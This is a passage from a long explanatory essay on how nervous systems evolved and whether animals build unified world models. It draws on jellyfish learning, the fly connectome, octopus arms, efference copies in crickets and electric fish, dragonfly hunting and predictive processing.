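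Box jellyfish can also learn from their collisions. In 2023, a team led by Jan Bielecki of Kiel University and Anders Garm of the University of Copenhagen found that they learn by association, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023). *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) had concluded that cnidarians do not. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the 2023 study, notes that nobody had previously shown convincingly that a cnidarian could learn to do something for the sake of its outcome.

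These jellyfish judge distance by contrast, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. In murky water, a nearby root looks dark and a distant one looks pale. For the experiment, Bielecki, Garm and colleagues put the jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall. The stripes looked like distant roots, and the animals bumped into the wall. Within minutes they were keeping about 50 per cent farther from it and hitting it half as often. In controls that Garm described on Science Friday's *Are Jellyfish Smarter Than We Think?* (2023), the jellyfish did not learn from the sight of the stripes alone or from collisions alone.

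The team also removed single rhopalia and showed them moving grey bars, using weak electric pulses to simulate collisions. After this training, a rhopalium responded to pale bars with the signals that would normally make the animal dodge. About 1,000 neurons, cut off from the rest of the body, could therefore link what the eyes saw to a simulated collision.

Barron and colleagues, citing evidence from worms, list learning that involves several senses among the abilities that a centralized nervous system made possible. Box jellyfish have no brain but link sight to touch using four centres called rhopalia, which casts doubt on the claim that an animal needs a brain to combine its senses. But each rhopalium is a dense cluster of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that a diffuse net could do the same. It also doesn't show that the jellyfish have a world model, since they may simply have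 learned to turn at paler stripes than before.

### Did brains evolve to save wiring?

Barron and colleagues suggest a different advantage of centralized nervous systems over nerve nets. They propose that centralization first spread because it let animals do the same things with less energy, and that new abilities followed. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain, for example, is 2 per cent of the body's mass but accounts for 20 per cent of its energy use.

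They compare two ways of connecting the parts of a nervous system. If each of n units links directly to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for 10 units and 4,950 for 100. If each unit links only to a shared hub, there are n links. Adding one more unit to a network of 100 takes 100 new links in the first case and one in the second.

Real nerve nets have far fewer connections than the all-to-all network, though. The neurons in Clytia's gonad, like those in the lining of Hydra's gut, connect only to their neighbours. A fairer comparison would include 100 neurons in a ten-by-ten grid, each linked only to those directly beside, above and below it.

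| Wiring of 100 neurons | Number of links | Most links a signal has to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron to every other | 4,950 | 1 |
| Each neuron to a hub | 100 | 2 |
| Each neuron to its neighbours in a grid | 180 | 18 |

Compared with the grid, the hub needs only 100 links instead of 180, but it needs more wire. With the hub in the middle of the grid, its links have a total length of about 380 times the spacing between neurons, compared with 180 times for the grid's links. The hub's advantage is that it provides a short route between distant neurons without passing through all the neurons in between.

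The economy argument works best for an animal that has to send many different signals between distant parts of its body. Barron and colleagues similarly say that a hub becomes worthwhile once an animal needs to combine information from several sense organs. Moving about may have made those sense organs worth having. In that case, economy and mobility are parts of one explanation, in which an active life creates the need for long-distance signals and a hub carries them efficiently.

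### Five architectures and their costs

Barron and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole history of nervous systems. They distinguish five architectures by how signals flow, each building on earlier ones. They do not rank the architectures, because a simple nervous system may suit a small, short-lived animal better than a complex one.

| Architecture | Examples | How signals flow | What could evolve afterwards |
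|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra, jellyfish | Locally, from sensory cells to nearby muscles | Coordination of a larger body, simple learning |
| Centralized | Flatworms, nematodes | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Coordination of the whole body, learning across senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops that return results to earlier stages | Working memory, learning to link events separated in time |
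| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Through several loops that run in parallel and affect one another | Detailed prediction over short and long times |
| Reflective | Humans | Through loops that can represent and change their own routing | Efficient use of language, learning how best to tackle a task |

Saving energy could have driven the later changes too. A recurrent network can pass a signal through the same neurons several times, whereas a one-way network needs a new layer of neurons for each step. The recurrent network is slower but needs fewer cells, so selection would favour it whenever the energy saved outweighed the delay. The first animal with recurrent connections may have behaved exactly as its parents did. Working memory could have evolved later, once activity was circulating through them.

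The laminated architecture comes closest to what a unified world model needs. According to Barron and colleagues, it lets an animal use one internal representation for several purposes, but two processes interfere with each other when they need the same representation at once. On their account, animals had brains long before they had this architecture, which fits the idea that brains and shared models had different causes.

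Barron and colleagues describe their account as a "how possibly" explanation, meaning that it gives a route evolution could have taken, without evidence that it did. A direct test would be to look for lineages whose nervous systems condensed while their way of moving stayed the same, which economy could explain but the mobility argument could not. Lineages that became more active and combined more senses but kept a diffuse nerve net would count against both explanations.

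Centralization also makes a nervous system more vulnerable to damage. If a predator bites through the hub in the 100-neuron example, every neuron loses contact with every other, whereas signals in the grid can go around a damaged neuron. In the nineteenth century, George Romanes cut the bells of living jellyfish into complicated patterns and found that waves of contraction still travelled around the cuts. Later work showed that skin cells can carry such signals too, so the nerve net may not be solely responsible. Even among animals with brains, a nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

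The other drawback is a serial bottleneck. The patches of a nerve net can all work at the same time, but signals that must pass through one centre may be delayed while it processes others. Barron and colleagues think the later architectures have only partly overcome this delay.

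## Local control in animals that have brains

An animal with a brain can avoid part of this delay by letting circuits close to the muscles control much of its movement. Fruit flies and octopuses both seem to do this, although both have a central brain. Having neurons gathered into a brain therefore doesn't determine which part of an animal controls its actions.

### A wiring diagram of a fly's brain and nerve cord

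A fly's nerve cord runs along the underside of its body and, like a vertebrate's spinal cord, contains the motor neurons for its limbs. Biologists had mostly mapped the brain and the cord in separate animals, so they could follow few pathways from one to the other. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped both in a single adult female. They cut her nervous system into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to trace the neurons. Correcting the tracing took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years.

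The brain and cord together contain about 160,000 neurons. About 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons run from the cord to the brain. The team used the map to compare two accounts of how a fly controls its behaviour. In one, sensory signals converge on a centre that chooses an action and sends out commands. In the other, many local circuits each control a part of the body, with looser links between them.

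### How the influence measure works

To choose between these accounts, Bates and colleagues needed to estimate how strongly any neuron affects any other, including through long chains of connections. They first gave each connection a weight equal to the share of the receiving neuron's synapses that come from the sending neuron. Suppose neuron C receives 80 synapses, 8 from A and 40 from B, and B receives 100, 30 of them from A. The weights are then 0.1 from A to C, 0.5 from B to C and 0.3 from A to B.

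The next step is to simulate a constant signal entering neuron A and let it spread through the network:

τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + s

Here r is the activity of every neuron, W holds all the weights, s is the injected signal and τ sets how quickly activity changes. Once the activity settles, dr/dt is zero, and the equation gives

r = (I − W)⁻¹s = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term Ws covers direct connections, W²s covers routes through one other neuron, and so on. With an injected signal of 1, C's activity is 0.1 by the direct route plus 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 through B, or 0.25 in total. In the real calculation, the team first rescaled the weights so that loops could not amplify activity without limit. They then took the logarithm of each result and added 24. The final score falls roughly in step with the number of synapses a signal has to cross. They calculated about 24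 billion of these scores.

The calculation treats every connection as positive, even though some neurons inhibit others. If B inhibited C in the example, the route through B would contribute −0.15, so A's overall effect would be to inhibit C slightly (−0.05), but the calculation would still give 0.25. Bates and colleagues left out the signs partly because they don't know all of them, and partly because an inhibitory neuron can also start a movement when it stops firing.

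### Local loops and behaviour modules

Most groups of motor neurons respond most strongly to sensors in the same part of the body, as do most neurons that control glands and internal organs. The throat's motor neurons, for example, respond most to the throat's own sensors, and swallowing changes what those sensors detect, which creates a feedback loop. More distant sensors have a weaker influence. Those in the crop, a pouch that stores food, could slow feeding as the crop fills.

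Ascending and descending neurons link these loops. Bates and colleagues sorted them by their connections into 17 clusters and matched 13 of these to activities such as walking, grooming, feeding and steering in flight. The other four seem to handle touch and other senses. One cluster probably responds to threats. It receives signals from visual neurons that detect approaching objects, and it influences leg and wing muscles and hormone-releasing cells. It could therefore start an escape and release the energy for it. Most of these labels are inferences, because biologists already knew the function of only about 9 per cent of the neurons.

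Some neurons in the same cluster form loops of their own. One descending neuron appears to extend the fly's legs for landing when a surface looms ahead. An ascending neuron that receives signals from the legs' sensors could inhibit that descending neuron, so contact with the surface could itself end the movement.

### Do learning and navigation centres only supervise?

The team also divided the whole brain and cord into 13 networks. Ten had an above-median influence on at least one group of motor or other output neurons. The exceptions were the network around the central complex, which keeps track of the fly's heading, and the two smell networks. The smell networks include most of the mushroom bodies, where flies learn to associate smells with outcomes. Bates and colleagues conclude that these regions are "supervisory but not essential for action".

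One fly circuit suggests how supervision might work. A mushroom-body neuron that probably learns to respond to safe smells connects to a descending neuron that makes the fly back away from something noxious. If the connection is inhibitory, as the team expects, a smell the fly has learned to treat as safe could suppress its retreat. The retreat circuits would work without the mushroom body, but experience could change when the fly uses them.

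The map is stronger evidence for local loops than for "not essential". Only 18 per cent of its synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, compared with 35 to 44 per cent in other large maps of fly nervous systems. The strengths of connections between different types of neuron are similar across the maps, so the gaps may not distort the overall pattern much. But the mushroom body's most numerous neurons, the Kenyon cells, have on average about 37 outgoing connections on this map and about 200 on an earlier one. The team may therefore have underestimated the mushroom body's influence.

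Any region many synapses away from the muscles also scores low on this measure, even if its signals determine whether the fly walks or stands still. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, one of the study's senior authors, calls it "kind of a mystery" that such weakly connected regions affect behaviour so much. Bates and colleagues cite stronger support from earlier experiments, in which disrupting these regions had only limited and specific effects on behaviour. Testing the new circuits will take similar experiments because, according to The Transmitter, researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and activity in flies and roundworms.

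### Robots with layered control

The fly's arrangement resembles subsumption architecture, a method of controlling robots that Rodney Brooks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers at the time divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. The execution system could not carry out an action until the sensing system had turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world and the planner had used that model to choose a course of action.

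Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided control by behaviour instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects. Higher layers make it wander, then explore, then build a map and plan routes. Brooks proposed eight levels, the highest of which would reason about how objects behave and use this to adjust the robot's plans. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running.

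If someone steps in front of such a robot while it is following a route on its map, the avoidance layer can turn it aside without using the map. If the mapping layer fails, the robot loses its route but still wanders without hitting things. Brooks intended the system for a robot that would map the laboratory's offices, so layered control can include a world model, though the robot can do many things without one.

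Bates and colleagues draw the comparison because some of the fly's clusters seem able to take over others. For example, the walking and threat clusters strongly influence the posture cluster, as they would need to if walking or escaping took priority over standing still. But the resemblance is looser than the engineering term suggests. Brooks specified which layers could suppress which, whereas the influence scores don't show whether one cluster suppresses or recruits another. Some clusters, such as those for steering in flight and turning the head, also influence each other about equally, so they are hard to rank as layers.

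### What an octopus's arms can do alone

An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts the total at 500 million: 45–50 million in the central brain, three-fifths in the arms, and most of the rest in the optic lobes, which process vision. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* gives the arms a larger share, about 350 million. A nerve cord runs down each arm, with a ganglion for each of its 200–300 suckers. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres link the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, or roughly one for every 10,000 neurons in the arms. These fibres can't carry everything the arms detect to the brain, so the arms must process much of it themselves.

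An octopus arm can still make organized movements after losing its connection to the brain. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) touched or electrically stimulated such arms, which extended almost as they do in an intact animal. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes severed arms that accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, a bitter chemical.

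The brain regulates this rejection reflex even though the arm can perform it alone. When experimenters removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses stopped rejecting objects. The reflex returned if the experimenters spared one part of that region, the inferior frontal system. The lower brain therefore seems to inhibit the reflex, while the inferior frontal system makes it easier to trigger.

Recent anatomical work suggests how an arm coordinates itself. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the arm's nerve cord consists of repeated segments, and that several neighbouring segments must work together to control the arm's muscles. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, traced long bundles of fibres inside the cord, some mainly serving the suckers and others the arm muscles.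 Even the large bundle that connects the arm to the brain appears to carry some signals from one part of the arm to another. These bundles could let an arm coordinate movements along its length without help from the brain, though tracing fibres doesn't show what signals they carry.

### What the octopus's brain adds

An intact octopus can use its eyes to direct an arm. In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues built a three-compartment maze and visibly marked the compartment the animal had to reach. Octopuses learned to guide a single arm through the maze to the mark. The arm's own circuits could not have done this alone, because the information about the goal came from the eyes.

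Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, tested what an octopus's brain learns from an arm the animal can't see. A Y-shaped maze hid both the arm and the food. Six octopuses had to learn whether to reach left or right, and six others had to choose between a rough and a smooth tube. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports that five of the six octopuses in each group learned the task. They could then solve the maze with arms they had not used before, so what they had learned was not confined to the arm they had trained with.

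Gutnick described the octopus as having "one brain and eight very clever arms". The arms are also directly connected to one another, so what one arm learns might reach the others without passing through the brain. University of Chicago's *Octopus arms reveal an entirely new way of designing a nervous system* mentions a 1950s experiment in which manipulating an arm on one side of an octopus with brain damage produced a response in the arms on the other side. But passing on a reflex is much simpler than passing on a learned choice, so the learning more likely happens in the brain.

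The brain's contribution is harder to tell from the arms' when an octopus searches for food. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) let 14 octopuses reach into an opaque dome that hid an item. The animals usually searched with three to five arms at once. Their sweeps were not well aimed, and the first arm touched the item immediately in only a third of trials. The team suggests that the arms may perform these sweeps with little central control.

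After one arm had touched the item, the next arm to join it was an immediate neighbour 44 per cent of the time. Random choice among the other seven arms would have given about 29 per cent. Nerves between adjacent arms could explain the difference, but so could commands from the brain, or the neighbouring arms may just have been closer to the item.

### Signal delay in small and large animals

Local circuits can respond sooner because their signals have less far to go. If a sensor and the muscle it affects are both at distance d from the circuit that links them, the delay is roughly

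T = 2d/v + kδ

where v is the speed of the nerve fibres, k is the number of synapses the signal crosses and δ is the time each synapse takes. The following figures assume a speed of 2 metres per second and 1 millisecond (ms) per synapse, with two synapses in the local circuit and five on the route through the brain. They are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements.

| Animal and circuit | Distance each way | Travel time | Time at synapses | Total delay |
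|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-sized, local | 0.5 mm | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Fly-sized, through the brain | 2 mm | 2 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms |
| Octopus-sized, local | 10 mm | 10 ms | 2 ms | 12 ms |
| Octopus-sized, through the brain | 500 mm | 500 ms | 5 ms | 505 ms |

A crab pulling away from a sucker at 10 centimetres per second moves about a millimetre before the local circuit responds, but would move 5 centimetres before a response arrived through the brain. Delay is therefore a strong selection pressure for local control in the larger animal.

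A small animal faces the same problem when it moves fast. A wing that beats 200 times a second completes each beat in 5 ms, so a correction that goes through the brain would arrive during the next beat. The fly's nerve cord has to coordinate parts of the body to within milliseconds, according to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*. But a delay of 7 ms matters much less in a step that lasts 100 ms, so speed alone may not explain the local loops in a fly's legs. They could also exist to save wiring.

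Animals can also reduce the delay without moving control out of the brain. Many vertebrate nerve fibres have an insulating sheath that speeds up their signals. If signals travelled at 50 metres per second, the octopus-sized animal's route through the brain would take only 25 ms. Size therefore predicts local control only if nerves stay slow. An animal might also compensate for late signals by predicting them.

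### Advice from a shared model

A world model could affect what an animal does without controlling every muscle, by changing a local circuit's target. Suppose a circuit raises a leg until the signal it receives from a sensor reaches 10 units. If the brain halves that signal, the circuit will keep raising the leg until the sensor's original signal reaches 20. Bates and colleagues identify a descending neuron that could alter feedback in a similar way, by reducing touch signals from across the body. A weak connection at such a point could have a large effect on behaviour, which might partly resolve Wilson's puzzle.

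An animal organized like this could still pass the one-changed-fact test if it used a shared map to choose its escape route while circuits near its legs controlled each step. So the low influence of the fly's learning and navigation centres is not evidence against a unified model.

It isn't evidence for one either. The ascending and descending neurons that the mushroom body influences most strongly are mainly those for walking and for steering on foot and in flight, so a fly could in principle use a smell it learned about while walking to guide its flight. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to train flies on foot and test them in the air. Even if the flies did use the smell in flight, they might only have learned to like or dislike it, without predicting anything about their surroundings. The octopus maze experiments leave a similar gap, because the animals used different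 arms to apply what they had learned, but always to get food from the same kind of maze, never for another purpose such as escape.

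## How animals predict what they will sense

An animal's own movements change what it senses. When an eye turns, the image of the scene slides across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The image would slide in the same way if the eye stayed still and the whole scene moved in the opposite direction. An animal that confused the two might flinch when it moved its own eyes, or miss a predator that moved at the same time.

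### Subtracting the effects of movement

The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed a solution in 1950. When the brain commands a movement, it also sends a copy of the command to the parts that handle the senses, which use it to discount whatever the movement causes. Biologists call this copy a corollary discharge or an efference copy. A mechanism that predicts the sensory result of a command is a forward model. What remains after the subtraction is the prediction error:

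prediction error = sensed input − predicted input

Suppose the brain commands the eye to turn 10 degrees to the right. It predicts that the image will shift 10 degrees to the left, or −10 degrees if shifts to the right count as positive. The table compares this ordinary turn with three other cases.

| Event | Predicted shift | Sensed shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eye turns and nothing else moves | −10 | −10 | 0 |
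| The eye turns while a beetle crawls 3 degrees to the right (beetle's image) | −10 | −7 | +3 |
| A finger pushes the eye 10 degrees to the right | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| The brain commands a turn but the eye muscles are paralysed | −10 | 0 | +10 |

In the second case, the error equals the beetle's own movement. In the last two, the calculation gives a false result, and people in those situations do see movement that isn't there. Pressing gently on one eye through the lid makes the room seem to move, and people with paralysed eye muscles report that the scene jumps when they try to look sideways.

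Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea by twisting a fly's head upside down and fixing it there, which reversed left and right in its view. A normal fly turns by reflex to follow a moving scene. With its view reversed, the fly circled endlessly among visible stripes, as the subtraction predicts. When it turned right by 10 degrees, it expected a shift of −10 but sensed +10, and the error of +20 drove it further to the right. If the fly had simply switched the reflex off while walking, the reversal would have made no difference. The reflex can't always work alone either, because it would undo every turn a normal fly made by choice.

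Some animals avoid the problem without predicting anything. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, describe the larva of *Platynereis*, which has flow-sensing cells at the tip of its head. As the larva swims, the water there stays almost still relative to its body, so the cells probably register little of the flow it creates and respond mainly to outside currents. Garm, Oskarsson and Nilsson (2011) reported that in box jellyfish, a heavy crystal keeps one eye on each rhopalium pointing upwards however the bell tilts.

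Jékely and colleagues therefore regard corollary discharge as a later refinement that many animals do without. They also stress that self-caused input can be useful. A bacterium finds food by swimming and sensing whether the concentration of a chemical rises, and a moving animal can tell where it is heading by the point from which everything else in its view spreads outwards.

Where animals do use corollary discharge, copying the command may not be enough to predict what they will sense. Fish detect water flow with the lateral line, a system of sensors along the body. Commands to swim reduce activity in the nerves of these sensors, and the reduction can continue while the fish glides with its muscles at rest. Water still flows past the sensors during the glide, so Jékely and colleagues conclude that the fish has to account for its body's inertia when predicting the consequences of the command.

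### Merker's argument for one stable world

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) that the sensory disturbances caused by an animal's own movement favoured a single stable representation of its surroundings. A mobile animal may have several sense organs on jointed and swivelling parts of its body, and each organ's input changes whenever the organ moves. To act, the animal needs to know where things are, with the effects of these movements removed.

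Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, traces the problem in vertebrates to eyes that can turn in their sockets. Once they can, a position on the retina no longer corresponds to a fixed direction from the head or body. The direction of an object relative to the body becomes

direction = position in the eye's view + angle of the eye + angle of the head

Suppose a cat's eyes point 20 degrees to the right of its nose, and its head points 30 degrees to the right of its body. A mouse that appears 5 degrees to the left of the centre of its view is then −5 + 20 + 30 = 45 degrees to the right of its body. If the cat also hears a rustle 15 degrees to the right of its nose, and its ears keep still relative to its head, the sound comes from 15 + 30 = 45 degrees to the right of its body. The two directions match once both are measured from the body, so the cat can treat the sight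 and the sound as one mouse, even though it saw the mouse to the left of centre and heard the rustle to the right.

A shared map also reduces the number of conversions an animal needs. If an animal has four moving sense organs and six behaviours that use them all, correcting each sense separately for each behaviour takes 4 × 6 = 24 conversions. With a shared map, it needs only ten: four to bring the senses into the map and six to turn positions on the map into movements. The map doesn't reduce the number if each behaviour uses only one sense, as might happen in a simple animal.

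Merker adds a second benefit of a shared map. An animal has to rank its needs, choose a target and choose a movement, and the best choice in each case depends on the other two. A slightly thirsty deer might reasonably drink at a stream directly ahead but ignore the same stream behind a steep bank. Merker accepts that separate systems could make the three choices independently, as in Brooks's layered robots, but argues that an animal would choose better if the systems could constrain one another within one set of spatial coordinates. On this argument, selection might favour a shared map for its efficiency, but animals can survive without one.

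Merker locates the earliest such map in vertebrates in the roof of the midbrain, called the tectum, or the superior colliculus in mammals. It contains stacked maps of the directions from which sights, sounds and touches come. Even jawless vertebrates have a tectum. Merker suggests that it began as little more than a flat map of directions on which prey or predators appeared as moving spots. Later additions made it more useful. For example, a frog can sidestep a barrier while hunting only if its tectum receives signals from the brain region just in front of it.

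To keep the scene stable, the brain must shift its record of where every object is in the eye's view each time the eye turns. Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg found signs of this in monkeys in 1992. Some neurons in the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, began responding to a spot of light before the eye moved if the movement was about to bring the spot into the part of the view they normally respond to.

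A map that does this meets part of the definition of a world model, because it predicts how sensory input will change after an action. But the only actions it covers are turns of the eyes, head or body. It need not predict that a branch will break or that a ledge will be too high to climb.

Animals with damage to the colliculus provide evidence that several behaviours use the map. They are harder to distract with new sights and no longer flee from visual threats, according to Merker's *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013). Looking towards food and running from danger have little in common except that the animal must select a place to turn to, and Merker thinks the colliculus makes that selection. But the colliculus sends its signals for different kinds of behaviour along separate pathways, so the damage might instead destroy two neighbouring circuits with little in common.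 The one-changed-fact test would help distinguish these explanations.

The claim that moving eyes caused the map to evolve is harder to test. Merker contrasts vertebrates with insects, whose brains have less command over the body. Insects' eyes are fixed to their heads, which fits the claim, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and vertebrates count as only one case because they inherited their midbrain map from one ancestor. Octopuses, mantis shrimps and jumping spiders evolved movable eyes or retinas separately. If they also have more integrated maps than their relatives with less mobile eyes, they would be independent cases supporting the claim.

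### Consciousness and robots

Merker also claims that consciousness is the simulation of a body within a stable world. In the 2007 article, he supports this with evidence that children born without a cerebral cortex are conscious, and that other mammals still pursue goals after losing theirs. Chittka et al. (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, similarly say that consciousness may have evolved as animals came to build a unified simulation of themselves in their environment. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, connects feeling with the copied command itself.

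The argument about selection doesn't depend on whether animals are conscious, because selection acts on what they do. A stable map would help a cat catch a mouse whether or not the cat experienced anything. Evidence that an animal is conscious also would not show that the animal uses the same map for feeding and fleeing.

The computer scientist Stan Franklin extended the argument to machines in *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, a reply to Merker that also answers possible objections to the claim about evolutionary pressure. In a 2008 essay, *A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?*, Franklin, Baars and Ramamurthy argued that giving a mobile robot a stable, coherent perceptual field might be a small step towards machine consciousness.

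A robot with a swivelling camera faces the same geometric problem and can solve it without consciousness. An engineer can read the camera's angle from its motor and add it to the position of each object, which puts the objects on a common map. But the engineer can also write a separate correction for each behaviour, or mount the camera rigidly and make the robot stop before it looks. A moving sensor can therefore make a common map useful, but not necessary, in both designed and evolved systems.

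### How crickets hear while they sing

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The song can exceed 100 decibels at its own ears, which could dull its hearing so much that it fails to detect a rival or predator when it pauses.

James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig showed in 2002 that a corollary discharge protects the cricket's hearing. They removed one forewing so that the cricket made singing movements without producing sound, then played sounds to it. Auditory neurons responded less to sounds played during a silent chirp than to sounds played between chirps. Because the cricket was silent, its own noise could not have caused this reduction. The reduction also occurred when the cricket's nervous system produced the rhythm of song without moving the wings, which ruled out feedback from the wings as the cause.

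In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), Poulet and Hedwig traced the effect to a single type of neuron that fires in time with the song and inhibits auditory neurons. When they made this neuron fire in a resting cricket, the auditory neurons became less responsive. When they silenced it during singing, the inhibition weakened.

This prediction is local and very simple. The neuron signals when a loud noise is due, and the auditory system responds less to every sound at that moment, including a rival's. It does not subtract an expected song from the incoming sound. A cricket could have this protection without representing its surroundings at all, and its other behaviours would gain little from access to the neuron's signal.

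### How electric fish learn to cancel their own pulses

Mormyrids are African fish that produce brief electric pulses and detect objects by how the objects distort the resulting electric field. They also have receptors for the much weaker fields that other animals produce, and the fish's own pulses disturb those receptors.

Curtis Bell found in 1981 that the fish learns to cancel this disturbance. He gave fish a drug that stopped the electric organ from working, while the brain kept sending it commands. After each command, he delivered an artificial electrical stimulus. Over several minutes, neurons in the first brain region to receive the signals responded less and less to the command and stimulus together. When Bell removed the stimulus, the command alone produced a response opposite to the one the stimulus had caused. If the stimulus had excited a neuron, the command now inhibited it.

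Suppose the pulse normally raises a neuron's activity by 20 units. After learning, the command triggers a signal of −20 at the same moment, and the two cancel. If a worm adds 2 units, the neuron's activity changes by 20 + 2 − 20 = 2, the worm's contribution alone. If the pulse fails to occur, the change is −20, the negative image that Bell recorded.

Later experiments showed how the signal forms. Each command activates many small neurons after different delays, and these neurons connect to the neuron whose input needs correcting. When one of them is active just before the receiving neuron fires, the connection between them weakens. Self-caused excitation arrives at the same delay after every command, so the connections active around that time weaken until the extra firing stops. Excitation from a passing worm arrives at varying delays, so it doesn't consistently weaken the same connections.

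The effects of the fish's pulse also depend on the fish's posture and surroundings. In *An internal model for canceling self-generated sensory input in freely behaving electric fish*, Wallach and Sawtell (2023) altered the feedback that swimming fish received from their own pulses and found that neurons could store several predictions at once and apply the one that fit the current sensory state.

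The circuit therefore does far more than the cricket's neuron. It learns from experience, predicts the size and timing of the input, and takes circumstances into account. But the model is local, since it corrects one kind of sensory signal at the first stage of processing. Any behaviour that uses electric sensing may receive the corrected signal, but this doesn't give it access to the model that produced the signal. A fish could have many such circuits, one for each sense, with no way for one to use what another had learned.

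### How dragonflies steer towards prey

A dragonfly has to predict something outside itself, the movement of its prey. It catches flying insects, often within half a second of taking off. If, to use round numbers, prey crosses its view at 200 degrees per second and visual signals take 50 milliseconds to affect its muscles, a dragonfly that only reacted would always aim 10 degrees behind the prey.

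In *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering* (2015), Mischiati, Lin and colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies and filmed how their heads and bodies moved as they hunted real and artificial prey. The dragonflies turned their heads to keep the prey's image nearly still in the sharpest part of their vision, compensating in advance for both the prey's expected motion and their own bodies' turns. They also turned their bodies to line up with the prey's flight path, and most of these turns were not reactions to changes in the prey's course. When the prey changed course unexpectedly, the dragonflies used vision to correct themselves after a delay.

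Mischiati and colleagues concluded that the dragonfly combines a forward model of its body, a model for choosing the commands that will produce a desired movement, and a model of how prey moves. They inferred these models from how the dragonflies flew and did not record the neurons responsible. The prey model might be simple, such as an assumption that the prey will keep moving as it has been.

The dragonfly's predictions are shared more widely within its body than the cricket's or the fish's, because they coordinate its head with its wings and combine prey motion with self-motion. But the dragonfly used all of them for one behaviour, hunting. To show that they belong to a unified world model, researchers would have to find that something the dragonfly learned while hunting, such as a change in how its damaged wing responds, also affected how it chased off a rival or avoided a bird.

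### Predictive processing

Crickets, electric fish and dragonflies each have a particular reason to predict. Predictive processing is the theory that brains work mainly by predicting their input and using the errors to correct the predictions. In its simplest form, the correction is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (sensed input − predicted input)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the brain trusts the new evidence. It depends on the uncertainty of the estimate (P) and of the senses (R), both expressed as variances: k = P/(P + R).

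Suppose a heron expects a fish to be 10 centimetres below the surface, but at a glance it looks 14 centimetres deep. In murky water, P might be 4 and R might be 12, so k = 4/16 = 0.25 and the new estimate is 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 11 centimetres. In clearer water, R might fall to 4, which makes k = 0.5 and the estimate 12 centimetres. The electric fish adjusts its cancelling signal in a similar way, with each error changing the next prediction a little.

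Rao and Ballard applied the idea to vision in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999). In their computer model, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of the units that signalled errors responded strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as many real neurons do. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so a higher level could predict the middle of a long line from the parts on either side, which left little error. A short line lacked those parts, so the error was large.

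The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much broader version, the free-energy principle, according to which every organism acts to minimize a quantity related to how surprising its sensations are. An animal can do this by changing its estimates or by acting to make its predictions come true. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have developed related accounts of perception and the mind.

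### Evidence from mice and monkeys

Much of the evidence comes from mammals. In 2012, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener let mice run on a ball in front of a display that moved as they ran. When the display briefly froze while a mouse kept running, some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, became highly active. They seemed to signal that the scene should have moved. Attinger, Wang and Keller later raised mice whose only visual experience was of a display that moved independently of their running. These mice had weaker responses to the freeze, as expected if mice learn the prediction from experience.

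Muzzu and Saleem offered a simpler explanation in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* (2021). They showed mice stripes that moved independently of the animals' running, and found strong responses when the stripes stopped. The responding neurons tended to prefer slow movement, and running strengthened their responses. Such a neuron would respond to the stop without comparing it with a prediction. In a 2023 reply, Keller's group measured the response to stopping and the mismatch response in the same neurons, and found that the response to stopping, even when amplified by running, did not account for the mismatch response.

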